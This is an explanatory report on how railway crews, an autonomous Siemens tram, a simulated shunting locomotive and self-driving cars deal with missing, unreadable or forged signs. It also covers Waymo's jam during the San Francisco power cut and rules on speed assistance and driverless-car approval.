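A painted or covered sign still leaves something in the image. A detector could be trained to label a blackened disc or a bag on a post as an unreadable sign, which would give the car a bounding box to check and a reason for caution. Damage classifiers like the one in the patent by Pohl and colleagues already try to identify such conditions, but only at locations given by a map. An empty post is a weaker clue, since it may once have carried a street name or an advert. If the post is gone too, the car can detect the loss only if it already has information that a sign belongs there.

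## Trains and trams that expect a signal at a known place

Railway drivers must know where the signals on their line are, so they can notice when one is missing. Under the General Code of Operating Rules, or GCOR (2025), which many American railroads share, a crew that finds a signal improperly displayed, or a signal, flag or sign absent from its usual place, must "regard the signal as displaying the most restrictive indication it can give". A signal that can show "stop" therefore counts as showing "stop", whether its lamp has failed or somebody has knocked it down. The crew must also promptly report the problem to the dispatcher, who directs the trains on the line.

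Signalling equipment follows the same principle. A federal regulation dating from 1968, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Signal control circuits; requirements*, requires a signal to show its most restrictive aspect when a train occupies the section of track ahead, when the points (the movable rails at a junction) are not properly closed, or when the control circuit loses power. A cut wire thus has the same effect on the signal as a train on the line. The operating rule covers the remaining case, where the signal itself is missing.

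### Obeying the strictest possibility

Drivers can also apply the principle to a signal that is only partly visible. In Sydney, according to RailSafe's *Irregular signal indications* (2024), a driver who cannot see one light of a colour-light signal must act on the most restrictive combination that fits the remaining lights. If S is the set of indications that the signal at this place can show, and E is what the driver sees, the driver obeys

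the most restrictive s in S that is consistent with E.

Suppose a signal has two lamps, and green over green means "clear", green over red means "caution" and red over red means "stop". If the upper lamp is green and the lower one is dark, the signal could mean "clear" or "caution", so the driver obeys "caution", the stricter of the two. If both lamps are dark or the whole signal is missing, all three meanings remain possible, so the driver stops.

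The answer depends on S as well as E. A missing warning signal that can show only "clear" and "caution" counts as showing "caution". A speed board can show only the number painted on it, so that number is its most restrictive indication. If the board is missing, the driver has to know the number from memory or paperwork.

The danger of missing a speed board also depends on the boards before it, according to *Safety violations on speed restriction signs detection*, a VALU3S test plan for camera systems on trains. A train running at 100 km/h that misses a 60 board enters the slow section 40 km/h too fast. If it obeys that board but misses the next one, which raises the limit to 80, it only loses time.

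### Why the rule needs route knowledge

A driver can recognise that a signal is "absent from its usual place" only if they know where that place is. American law therefore requires locomotive engineers to be qualified on the physical characteristics of the territory they drive over. According to eCFR's *Requirements for locomotive engineers unfamiliar with physical characteristics*, an engineer without that qualification generally needs the help of a pilot who knows the line. Transport Canada's *Canadian rail operating rules* (2025) likewise require employees to be familiar with the territory they operate over.

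The Canadian rules also require the crew to know the indication of each fixed signal before passing it. Crew members call out signals to each other as they identify them, as well as certain signs, such as stop signs and boards that lower the speed limit. If the driver overlooks a signal, a colleague waiting for the call may correct them.

Some rules apply at a location whether or not a sign is there. Under GCOR, trains must approach drawbridges and level crossings with other railways prepared to stop, unless signals protect them. If a thief takes the stop sign from such a crossing, a crew that knows the line still arrives ready to stop.

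The rule does not work for protection that has no usual place. In Canada, a blue flag on a standing wagon means that people are working nearby and nobody may move the wagon. Removing the flag means that the wagon is safe to move. If someone steals the flag, the wagon therefore looks as if the work is finished, and route knowledge would not expose the theft. Transport Canada's rules address this by allowing only workers of the same class as those who put up the flag to remove it.

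### Temporary boards and written orders

Railways also put up temporary boards, for example at a stretch of damaged track, and a driver cannot know these from experience. In Canada, the crew receives written orders that list the restrictions on its route. A yellow signal stands at least two miles before a slow section and a green one just beyond it. Transport Canada sets out what a crew must do when the order and the trackside disagree:

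| Written order | At the trackside | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| Track work ahead | A signal is missing | Act as though it were there, and report it |
| Slow track ahead | A signal is missing | Keep to the speed in the order, and report it |
| None | A yellow or green signal | Slow to 10 mph and call the traffic controller at once |
| None | A red signal, or yellow over red | Stop and call the traffic controller |

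If the board is stolen, or the order is lost or forgotten, the other still protects the crew. A forged yellow board causes some delay, because the controller has to check with the engineering supervisor before letting the train return to normal speed. A car has no such check when it meets a roadworks sign that is not on its map.

The rules also cover tampering that leaves a signal standing. Canadian crews must assume the most restrictive indication if they know or suspect that a signal is damaged. They must also stop and call if a signal's indication does not normally follow from the previous signal's. In Sydney, drivers must also treat a signal as showing "stop" if they do not understand it or if it contradicts what is known about the line. The signaller then warns other drivers or holds the signal at "stop", depending on the signal's type. Nobody may use the signal to let trains proceed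 until it has been certified again.

### The Siemens tram in Potsdam

A machine can follow the same rule if it has a map in place of route knowledge. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (Palmer, Sema et al., 2020) describes a tram that did so on six kilometres of the Potsdam network in 2018. It carried hundreds of passengers during the InnoTrans trade fair, always with a safety driver on board.

The team entered each signal in the map by hand, with its height and type. Satellite positioning and motion sensors located the tram to within a few centimetres under open sky, and the operations centre supplied the track it was on. The software used this information to work out where the next signal should appear in the camera picture. It then cropped the picture to that region, which made the signal large enough for a neural network to recognise.

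German tram signals have a varying number of chambers, each with its own symbol, such as "stop" or "go straight". The network detected each lit chamber separately, because there were too many combinations to learn. Unlit symbols are often still visible, so the team added a label for empty chambers. They trained the network on 10,000 labelled pictures, which they varied artificially but never rotated or mirrored, presumably because that can change a symbol's meaning.

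They tested it on a further 700 pictures, chosen for their difficulty:

| Weather | Average precision | Average recall | Greatest distance for an accurate reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 0.65 | 0.75 | 80–100 m |
| Rain | 0.60 | 0.73 | 80 m |
| Sunshine with reflections | 0.49 | 0.48 | 70–80 m |

These figures are poor for a safety system, especially in sunshine, but they describe single pictures. The tram combined pictures from three cameras over time. A filter tracked the signal's state and allowed only possible combinations of chambers and possible changes between them. It also discarded detections of the wrong size, or of a state that the signal on the map could not show.

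The more important protection was that the tram kept planning to stop at each signal until the filter had identified the combination of lights that allowed it to go on. Each signal had a stopping point from which at least one camera could still see it. If the network missed the signal altogether, the tram stopped there. A bag over the signal or an empty post would also have stopped the tram, though Palmer and colleagues did not test either.

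This caution slows the tram somewhat. Its normal brakes slow it by about 1.2 m/s², so it needs about 80 metres (v²/2a) to stop from 50 km/h. In sunshine it could read a signal only from 70 to 80 metres away. If it approached at 50 km/h and first read the signal at 70 metres, it would already have braked for at least 10 metres and slowed to about 47 km/h. With a shorter reading distance, it would have to slow down more. The emergency brake would stop the tram in about 32 metres, but it can injure standing passengers, so the team left it to the safety driver.

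Planning to stop also needs an exception for a signal that changes late. Suppose the tram has read "go" and the signal then changes to "prepare to stop". If the tram braked too late, it could stop where no camera could see the signal, and it could not detect when to leave. The team therefore gave each signal a second location. If the tram could no longer stop before that location, it carried on past the signal.

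A human driver makes a similar decision at an amber light. At 50 km/h, a tram that is just too close to stop takes almost six seconds to cover the remaining 80 metres, so the warning phase has to last about that long. The exception is safe only if the original "go" was right, because the tram no longer acts on the signal once it is too close to stop.

Palmer and colleagues report that the tram never drove past a signal at which it should have stopped, and that it behaved robustly even in bad weather. They don't say how many signals it passed, so an error rate can't be calculated. The planning rule makes missed signals harmless on any route with a correct map, but consistently misreading "stop" as "go" would still have been dangerous.

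The team typed the speed limits into the tram's map, and the tram did not read speed boards. Paint on a board would not have affected it, but it would also have ignored a new temporary board. Obstacles were harder than signals because no map can list them. The radar mostly detected power poles and sleepers, and echoes from pedestrians were lost among theirs.

### Five hundred runs through a shunting yard

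In the KI-LOK project, Gruteser and colleagues simulated a locomotive moving through a small shunting yard to test how much a map of signal positions helps when the recogniser is unreliable. They built the yard as a formal model, a mathematical description of the signals, points, obstacles and train that lets software check whether a dangerous state occurs. The model passed photographs to a real YOLOv8 network and, in some settings, to the sign checker, which accepts a reading only if it finds two half-circles at the right angle.

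The photographs came from videos of the actual route and were sorted by place and signal state. In each step, the program picked a random photograph that matched the locomotive's position and the signal's state, and the network read it. Then either the locomotive moved forward (75% probability) or something in the yard changed, such as a signal switching (25%). A run ended when a dangerous situation arose, or when the locomotive reached the end of the route or could go no farther.

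The map served as a safety shield, a rule layer that blocks actions known to be unsafe regardless of the AI's output. The shield ignored any signal the network detected where the map had none. If the network detected nothing where the map had a signal, the shield stopped the locomotive before that signal.

The study used 500 simulations for each of six settings. In two of the settings, the checker did not test reports of stop signals, so it could not wrongly reject them.

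| Safeguards | Safe runs | Safe distance (model units) | False readings | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | None |
| Checker, except on stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | None |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Known positions | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Known positions and checker, except on stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Known positions and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

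With no safeguards, the locomotive was perfectly safe but useless, because the network often reported stop signals that weren't there and the first such report ended the run. All 500 runs ended this way, before the locomotive got far enough to read a real signal. The safety rate therefore has to be read together with the distance travelled, which Gruteser and colleagues measured for this reason.

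Both safeguards got the locomotive moving. The checker rejected every false reading. With the map, false readings still reached the controller, but it ignored those at places without a signal. More than two thirds of the readings in the map setting were false, yet it was the safest setting in which the locomotive made progress.

With the checker alone, 184 of the 500 runs were dangerous, because a locomotive without a map drives on when the checker wrongly rejects a "stop". With the map added, 185 were dangerous, even though the shield then stops the locomotive when an expected signal is not reported. With 500 runs, chance can shift such a percentage by about four points either way, so the test shows no clear difference in safety between these two settings. The 20-point gap between them and the map alone is far too large to be due to chance.

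### The change that nobody noticed

Gruteser and colleagues replayed individual runs to find the cause. The failure went like this:

1. The locomotive approaches a signal that is on the map and shows "track free". The network reads it correctly and the checker accepts the reading.
2. The shield now has the reading it was waiting for and allows the locomotive to continue.
3. The signal changes to "stop" while the locomotive is still approaching.
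4. The network misses the change, or reads "stop" correctly and the checker rejects the reading.
5. The controller receives nothing new, so the locomotive passes the stop signal.

The checker did harm even with a map because the shield could detect that a signal had never been read, but not that an old reading was out of date. The checker had rejected the "stop" that would have cancelled an earlier "track free", and the shield already had a reading, so it did not require another. Checking only the signals that let the locomotive pass brought the share of safe runs back to 80.4%, close to the result with the map alone.

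Leuschel and colleagues say the shield softens the effect of wrongly rejected readings, because the locomotive can stop at a known signal that it has not recognised. This is true of signals the locomotive never recognised. However, the table shows no overall benefit, so late changes must have undone whatever the shield gained.

One way to close the gap would be to make the permission to proceed expire. The locomotive would start braking after, say, five readings in a row in which the camera did not confirm "track free". In the test on generated images, the checker wrongly rejected 19% of the nano network's correct reports. If rejections were independent, five in a row would happen about once in 4,000 times (0.19⁵). They seldom are, so unnecessary stops would be more frequent, but each would only delay the train. Canadian crews already work this way, since they have to keep watching a signal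 for changes after calling it out.

With known signal positions as the only safeguard, 86 of 500 runs were still dangerous. The network can miss a change to "stop" even when the checker does not contribute to the error. The shield checks only the signal's position, so if the network misreads "stop" as "track free" at a place where the map has a signal, the shield lets the locomotive pass. The published count of false readings combines false stops and false permissions, so it does not show how often this happened.

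The percentages are a poor guide to how often the failure would occur in a real yard. The model made, on average, one change in the yard for every three movements of the locomotive, and signallers rarely change a signal that often in front of an approaching train. This probably made the failure look more common than it is. The random photographs may have had the opposite effect, because the network got a new picture at each step, while damage to a real signal would appear in every frame. Gruteser and colleagues say that they have not yet simulated real train rides and that doing so would need a simulator whose signals respond to the model.

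Leuschel and colleagues verified that the steering rules never lead the locomotive into a dangerous situation if it moves only after correctly detecting all signals, points, obstacles and the course of the track. They could verify this only for reduced versions of the model, for instance with known signal positions, because the full model has too many possible states to check in this way. The proof does not cover tampering that makes detection fail.

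### What a list of signals can reveal

The kinds of tampering a map helps with depend on what it contains. The next table compares a list of positions, a list that also gives the text or number on each fixed board, and a list combined with current written orders, as in Canada. The entries follow from how the lists work.

| Tampering or change | Positions only | Positions and contents | With current orders as well |
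|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed board stolen or covered | Noticed | Noticed, and the number is known | The same |
| Number on a fixed board altered | Not noticed | Noticed | Noticed |
| Signal showing "go" instead of "stop" | Not noticed | Not noticed | Not noticed |
| Temporary board stolen | Not noticed | Not noticed | Noticed, and the restriction is known |
| Genuine temporary board | Looks like a forgery | Looks like a forgery | Confirmed |
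| Forged board at a new place | Looks like a temporary board | Looks like a temporary board | Exposed |

The indication of a light signal or a movable shunting signal cannot be stored in advance, because it changes. If someone turns the disc of a stop signal to the angle for "track free", the signal is still in the right place and looks valid. The railway's best chance of noticing is the sequence rule, which works only if there is another signal before the tampered one.

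The shield ignores signals at unlisted places, which would be dangerous outside a simulation. A railway worker who finds a broken rail can stop trains anywhere with a red flag or a flare. In Canada, any object that anyone waves violently near the track counts as a signal to stop. A locomotive that accepts signals only at known positions would drive past all of these signals.

A train or tram would be safer if it used the map to reject unexpected permissions but obeyed "stop" anywhere. In the yard simulation, however, obeying every reported "stop" ended every run almost immediately. That rule therefore needs a recogniser that produces very few false stops, or a second check only for stop readings at unlisted places.

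The train also needs a current list of signals and an accurate position. If the railway removes a signal but forgets to update the list, the train stops for a signal that no longer exists, and somebody has to tell it to continue. A position error can make the system search the wrong part of the camera image. The Potsdam tram's positioning drifted more than expected in depot buildings, where it had no satellite reception, perhaps because its software assumed it moved like a car.

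### Signals in the cab

A railway can avoid most of these problems by sending the signal to the train. In the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), each train receives a movement authority, which states how far it may go. A screen in the cab shows the driver this distance and the permitted speed, and the on-board computer brakes if the train exceeds them.

The Potsdam tram calculated a similar limit from its camera readings. With in-cab signalling, the limit comes from the railway, so nobody can change it by painting a board. The train also doesn't have to notice a missing sign or signal, because if it receives no new authority, it must stop at the end of its old one.

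Lines without lineside signals still have block markers, which show where a section of track begins. The British rule module for signallers, *Failure of, or work on, signalling equipment* (2024), includes a procedure for trains approaching a missing marker. Markers matter most when the radio or the on-board equipment has failed and the driver has to find the end of the section by eye.

Sending signals directly to trains requires new equipment on the line and in every train that uses it. During the changeover, a railway also has to keep its old signals for trains that can't yet receive the new ones. In Potsdam, Palmer and colleagues deliberately used only equipment on the tram, which ruled out a radio link from the signals. Such a link would have made their camera network unnecessary, but every signal on the route would have needed one. On a busy main line, the expense brings automatic braking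 and removes the need for lineside signals. It is harder to justify for a shunting yard with slow traffic and a few dozen signs.

In-cab signalling also depends on a correct specification and correct data. When Leuschel's group and the signalling company Thales turned the specification of one version, ETCS Hybrid Level 3, into a formal model, they found more than 40 errors in the specification. Engineers could find these at a desk and correct them once for all trains, which is impossible with graffiti. Temporary speed restrictions are a more persistent weakness because somebody has to enter each one into the system. If nobody does, the driver's screen shows the normal speed.

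## Cars when a sign is missing, unreadable or contradicted by the map

A train crew must act as though a missing signal showed its strictest indication. American road law gives drivers nearly the opposite rule. Kansas Legislature's *Official traffic-control devices; required obedience; placement; presumptions* (2023) contains wording that many states have taken from the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law. A traffic rule that depends on a sign can't be enforced against a driver if the sign was out of position or not "sufficiently legible to be seen by an ordinarily observant person". Rules that don't depend on a sign still apply where there is none.

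New York's rule has nearly the same wording (FindLaw, 2021), as does South Dakota's, adopted in 1963 (Justia, *Requirement that official signal be in proper position and legible*, 2011). *Effect of absence of signs and signals* (1963), in the municipal code of Redmond, Washington, adds that a missing sign is no defence for breaking a rule that does not require a sign.

If somebody steals a stop sign, the police usually can't fine a driver for failing to stop there, but the driver must still follow the general rules on giving way. Those rules are weak protection, because drivers on the main road may not know that the sign is gone and still expect traffic from the side road to stop. The law determines who can be punished afterwards, so it is a poor guide for a car whose map shows that a stop sign stood there last week.

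Whether a sign is legally in force also depends on what people can see. A stop sign with a sticker computed to fool cameras stays in force as long as people can read it, and a pattern that only a camera takes for a sign has no force. Forgeries that look right to people are a harder case. The Kansas statute presumes that a sign in roughly the proper position is official until someone produces evidence otherwise, so a car that obeys a convincing forgery is doing what the law expects of a driver.

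German courts similarly ask whether a driver taking ordinary care could read the sign at a glance. A snow-covered stop sign generally still binds drivers because its shape identifies it, but a snow-covered speed limit sign generally does not. This matches the Munich experiments, in which the stop sign was much harder to make unrecognisable than the 30 speed limit sign.

### Speed assistance in European cars

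Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have intelligent speed assistance. The driver is still responsible for obeying the real limit, and the owner's manual must say so. Under the European Commission's rules, testers use two main methods to check how well the system determines the limit.

In the first test, testers drive the car past at least three kinds of speed limit sign, including an electronic one. The car's map must not contain these signs, because the test is meant to show that the car recognises temporary signs at roadworks. The car may get the information from other vehicles instead of its own camera.

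The second test is a 400-kilometre drive on public roads. Towns, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of it must be in darkness. The score is

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%,

where d_total is the distance that counts and d_correct is the part of it on which the car had the right limit. To pass, a car needs 90% overall and 80% on each type of road.

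Vandalised signs hardly affect either result. The testers assess signs that are in clear view for at least one second and have no significant damage or covering. On the long drive, they leave out any stretch whose sign is missing, partly hidden or turned the wrong way, unless the manufacturer asks them to include it. They can also ignore a false reading caused by a very lifelike but irrelevant sign.

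Suppose the signs that set the limit are missing on 20 of the 400 kilometres, and the car is right on 342 of the other 380. With those 20 kilometres excluded, it scores exactly 90% and passes. If they counted and the car had been wrong on all of them, it would score 85.5% and fail. If it had been right on all of them, the manufacturer could ask for them to count, and the score would rise to 90.5%.

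Leaving these stretches out makes sense, because otherwise the result would depend on how well the local council maintains its signs. But it means a buyer can learn almost nothing from a car's approval about what the car does at a missing sign.

Cars must show a question mark beside an assumed speed limit, but this rarely helps when a sign has been stolen, because the system usually still has the limit from the previous sign. A car that drives from a 50 zone into a 30 zone with no sign at the boundary will keep showing 50, and nothing will trigger a question mark unless its map lists the 30.

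The driver can always override the system, but if it is switched off, it comes back on at the next start. If the system limits the car's speed, pressing the accelerator harder than usual overrides it, and it may slow the car by no more than 3 m/s². At that rate, a false 30 km/h limit on a 100 km/h road would take six and a half seconds and about 117 metres to bring the car down to 30, which gives an attentive driver time to react. A false high limit only stops the car from warning a driver who is speeding.

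### How often the cars are wrong

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove three cars a little over 4,500 miles on British roads and published the results in June 2026. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports the share of the distance on which each car showed the right limit, as in the EU test, and the share of limit changes that each car displayed correctly.

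| Car | Right limit, by distance | Right limit, by change |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars showed the correct limit over more than 90% of the distance, but the MG was wrong at one change in four. These two measures give a rough estimate of how long a mistake lasts. If the stretches between changes are equally long, dividing the share of distance with a wrong limit by the share of changes missed gives the average part of a stretch that a car covers before it corrects itself. This is 8.7 / 25.7, or about a third, for the MG and about a sixth for the BMW. The wrong limit is shown just after the sign, where a driver entering a village most needs the new one.

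When the Tesla was wrong, it was usually off by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The Tesla also had trouble with LED signs and with country roads where its map was poorer.

The cars also displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, which Auto Express describes as not legal in the UK. Thatcham warns that such a reading can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the adaptive cruise control follows it. Checking readings against a list of legal limits would stop these errors. It would also catch a 30 altered to 80 in Britain, where the highest limit is 70 mph, but not in Germany, where 80 km/h is a common limit. Thatcham's published scores don't separate damaged signs from clean ones, so they don't show how much of the error comes from vandalism.

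Euro NCAP, which awards cars their safety stars, has drafted a stricter test protocol (2024) that gives points for accuracy above 80% by distance and above 80% by change. The MG would miss the second threshold. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for these systems, thinks the minimum should be 90% by change, which only the BMW reached. Euro NCAP had previously called the speed assistance in both the MG and the BMW 5 Series "adequate", according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

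### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Nobody on board a driverless taxi can overrule a wrong speed limit or wave the car through a junction. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates such taxis, and the traffic lights there went dark. No vandals were involved, but the cars faced the same problem as at a vandalised sign, because the instruction that belonged at the junction was missing.

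According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. A car may also request a "confirmation check" before it goes. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars, and it reports that they worked in smaller power cuts.

On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and suspended the service. Service resumed on Sunday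 evening (Fortune, 2025).

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate how overloaded the system was. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, calls on the company to be much more forthcoming. An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If the cars send 30 a minute, almost nobody waits. If they send 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait at its junction for 15 minutes.

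The check failed because the cars needed it at the same moment and for the same reason. One stolen stop sign produces only a handful of requests a day, which the same staff could answer easily. Extra cameras on a train share the check's weakness, because a single cause can affect them all at once.

Under the railway rule, a crew that stops at a dead signal similarly calls the dispatcher. That works on a line with few trains, each on its own track. A car that waits for permission in a city blocks the traffic behind it, including ambulances. Fortune also quotes Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, as finding the scale of the disruption concerning.

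Waymo's main change was to give the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that a car has less reason to request confirmation that a light is out. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and keep updating its training for first responders. The fleet update should help in the next power cut, but not with a single stolen sign, for which no regional information exists.

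### What to do when map and camera disagree

The next table lists suggested ways for a car that controls its own speed to combine its map with its camera. They are inferences from the legal rules, the speed assistance tests and the San Francisco jams, not an adopted standard.

| Map | Camera | Stop sign | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a sign | Reads the same sign | Stop | Adopt the limit |
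| Lists a sign | Sees a sign but can't read it | Stop | Adopt the map's limit and mark it as uncertain |
| Lists a sign | Sees no sign | Stop at the mapped place, then go on as at a junction without signs | Adopt the map's limit if it is lower, otherwise wait for a second source |
| Lists one sign | Reads a different one | Stop if either is a stop sign | Adopt the lower limit |
| Lists no sign | Reads a sign | Stop if ordinary braking is enough | Slow gently to a lower limit, but accept a higher one only after a second sign |
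| Lists no sign | Sees a sign but can't read it | Stop if it is octagonal | Keep to the lower of the current limit and the usual one for the road |
| Lists no sign | Sees no sign | Follow the general rules for junctions | Keep the current limit or the usual one for the road |

The car should report the sign to the road authority in every row except the first and last, where it detects no problem.

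For speed limits, the table conflicts with the European principle that a real sign showing a number takes precedence over the map. If the sign shows a lower number than the map, both rules lead to the lower number. They differ only when the sign shows a higher one, as with McAfee's taped sign, which the camera read as 85 where the map would have had 35. In such cases, either the authority has raised the limit or somebody has altered the sign.

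The European principle suits a display much better than a car that sets its own speed, because a driver can look at the road and judge whether 85 makes sense. One compromise is to display the number on the sign with a question mark and hold the cruise control at the lower limit until a second sign confirms the higher one. Where the authority really has raised the limit, cars will then drive too slowly until they reach another sign or get a new map. European rules require manufacturers to offer new map data only once a year.

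### Why the stricter reading is usually right

Let p be the probability that the stricter reading is correct. Let M be the harm to expect if the car ignores a real stop sign, and F the harm to expect if it stops for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

At a quiet junction, a needless stop delays the car by a few seconds, but missing a stop sign can kill somebody. If missing a real sign is 500 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance that the sign is real exceeds about 0.2%. A year-old map entry is far more likely than that to be correct.

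The threshold changes with the road. If a car on a motorway reads a sudden 5 km/h limit, as in Ma and colleagues' example, braking hard may cause a crash as bad as any the sign could prevent. M and F are then about equal, so the car should brake hard only if the sign is more likely real than not.

The car also has some control over F, because a gentle stop does much less harm than an abrupt one. A car at 50 km/h needs 48 metres to stop at a comfortable 2 m/s². If the map lists the stop sign, the car can start slowing at that distance without having seen the sign. If an unlisted sign comes into view later than that, the car has no room for a gentle stop. The stricter reading therefore does the least harm for signs on the map and the most for new ones, so the table specifies ordinary braking for new signs.

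In San Francisco, the cars were right to stop at the dark lights, but they caused harm by not leaving again. A stopped car needs a rule for when to move off that doesn't depend on an answer from somebody else. At a missing stop sign, it can go once the junction is clear, as it would if the sign were there. At a dark signal, a car that assumed the strictest indication, red, and waited for green would stand there until the power came back. Treating the signal as a four-way stop is a sensible compromise between that and driving through. A car that can't decide should wait at the roadside before the junction.

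The formula also applies to one car at a time, whereas a fleet repeats the same choice at every junction. One car waiting a minute for confirmation causes little disruption, but several waiting at the same crossing can block the street. F therefore has to include the effect on traffic when many cars react in the same way.

### How a false map entry spreads

The stricter reading gives the map a lot of power, because a car will stop for a sign that only the map contains. A physical forgery affects the cars that pass it while it stands. A false map entry reaches every car that uses the map, and it can outlast the forgery that caused it. This can happen in a few steps:

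1. Somebody puts up a pattern that cameras take for a stop sign, and several cars report a new sign.
2. The map operator's software sees that the reports agree and adds the sign. The agreement proves little, because the cars run the same recognition software and the pattern fools all of them.
3. The next update sends the entry to the whole fleet.
4. Somebody takes the pattern down. The cameras now see nothing, but the cars stop anyway, because their map lists a sign.
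5. Other systems see traffic stopping there and treat it as a sign that drivers obey. Mobileye gives new signs less weight when other cars don't follow them, and cars that stop because of the map could defeat that check.

After a stop sign is stolen, every passing car reports it missing. If the operator deletes the map entry after enough reports, the fleet loses the only record that made its cars stop there.

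A map operator can guard against both errors by recording where each entry came from. It could delete a stop sign from the map only when the road authority confirms that it has removed the sign, and set an expiry date for entries based only on camera reports. Cars also need to report what their cameras detected without input from the map. Otherwise a car will report a sign because the map lists it, and the operator will count that report as new evidence that the sign is there.

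Any large fleet will produce some false reports, so an expiry date can also fail to remove a forged sign from the map. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 cars a day pass the place where the forgery stood and 1% of them wrongly report a stop sign there. If a single report renews the entry, about two reports a day will keep it on the map indefinitely. The operator has to compare the share of passing cars that report the sign, which would be 1% here and perhaps more than 90% for a real sign.

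### Approval rules for driverless cars

The speed assistance rules allow the system to switch itself off while an automated system controls the car's speed, so driverless cars need their own rules. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale.

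The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries concerned on 30 July. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts rely mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring cars in use than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the technical regulation sets no single performance figure.

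These accounts describe general duties but no specific rule for illegible signs. The car must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, comply with traffic rules, and drive at least as well as a competent human. These duties don't settle what it should do where a stop sign has been stolen. Under the Kansas wording, a car that doesn't stop breaks no enforceable rule about the sign. A competent driver on the road for the first time wouldn't stop either, while one who lives nearby probably would. Whether the car has to stop depends on which of these drivers the approval authority has in mind. A car with a map is in the local driver's position, so it seems reasonable to hold it to that standard.

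The draft regulation also addresses unreasonable disruption of traffic. The United Kingdom has proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), to make clear that a car may slow for traffic lights or wait for a gap even though others have to adjust. Stopping briefly at a dark light would presumably count as normal under this guidance, but standing there for several minutes because nobody has answered a request is much harder to defend.

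The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which require the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios, according to EUR-Lex. This requirement covers vandalised signs only if they count as a relevant scenario. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a Delft master's thesis written before the UN texts, Gao argued that vehicle rules examine the vehicle and its parts and largely neglect outside threats such as tampered signs.

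A safety case can cover such threats if the authority asks for them. Testers could put a bag over a mapped stop sign, paint out the number on a speed limit sign and set up a forged sign that isn't on the map, then record how the car responds, including how hard it brakes. They could repeat the stop sign test with a hundred cars at once, because a test with one car would not have shown the San Francisco failure.
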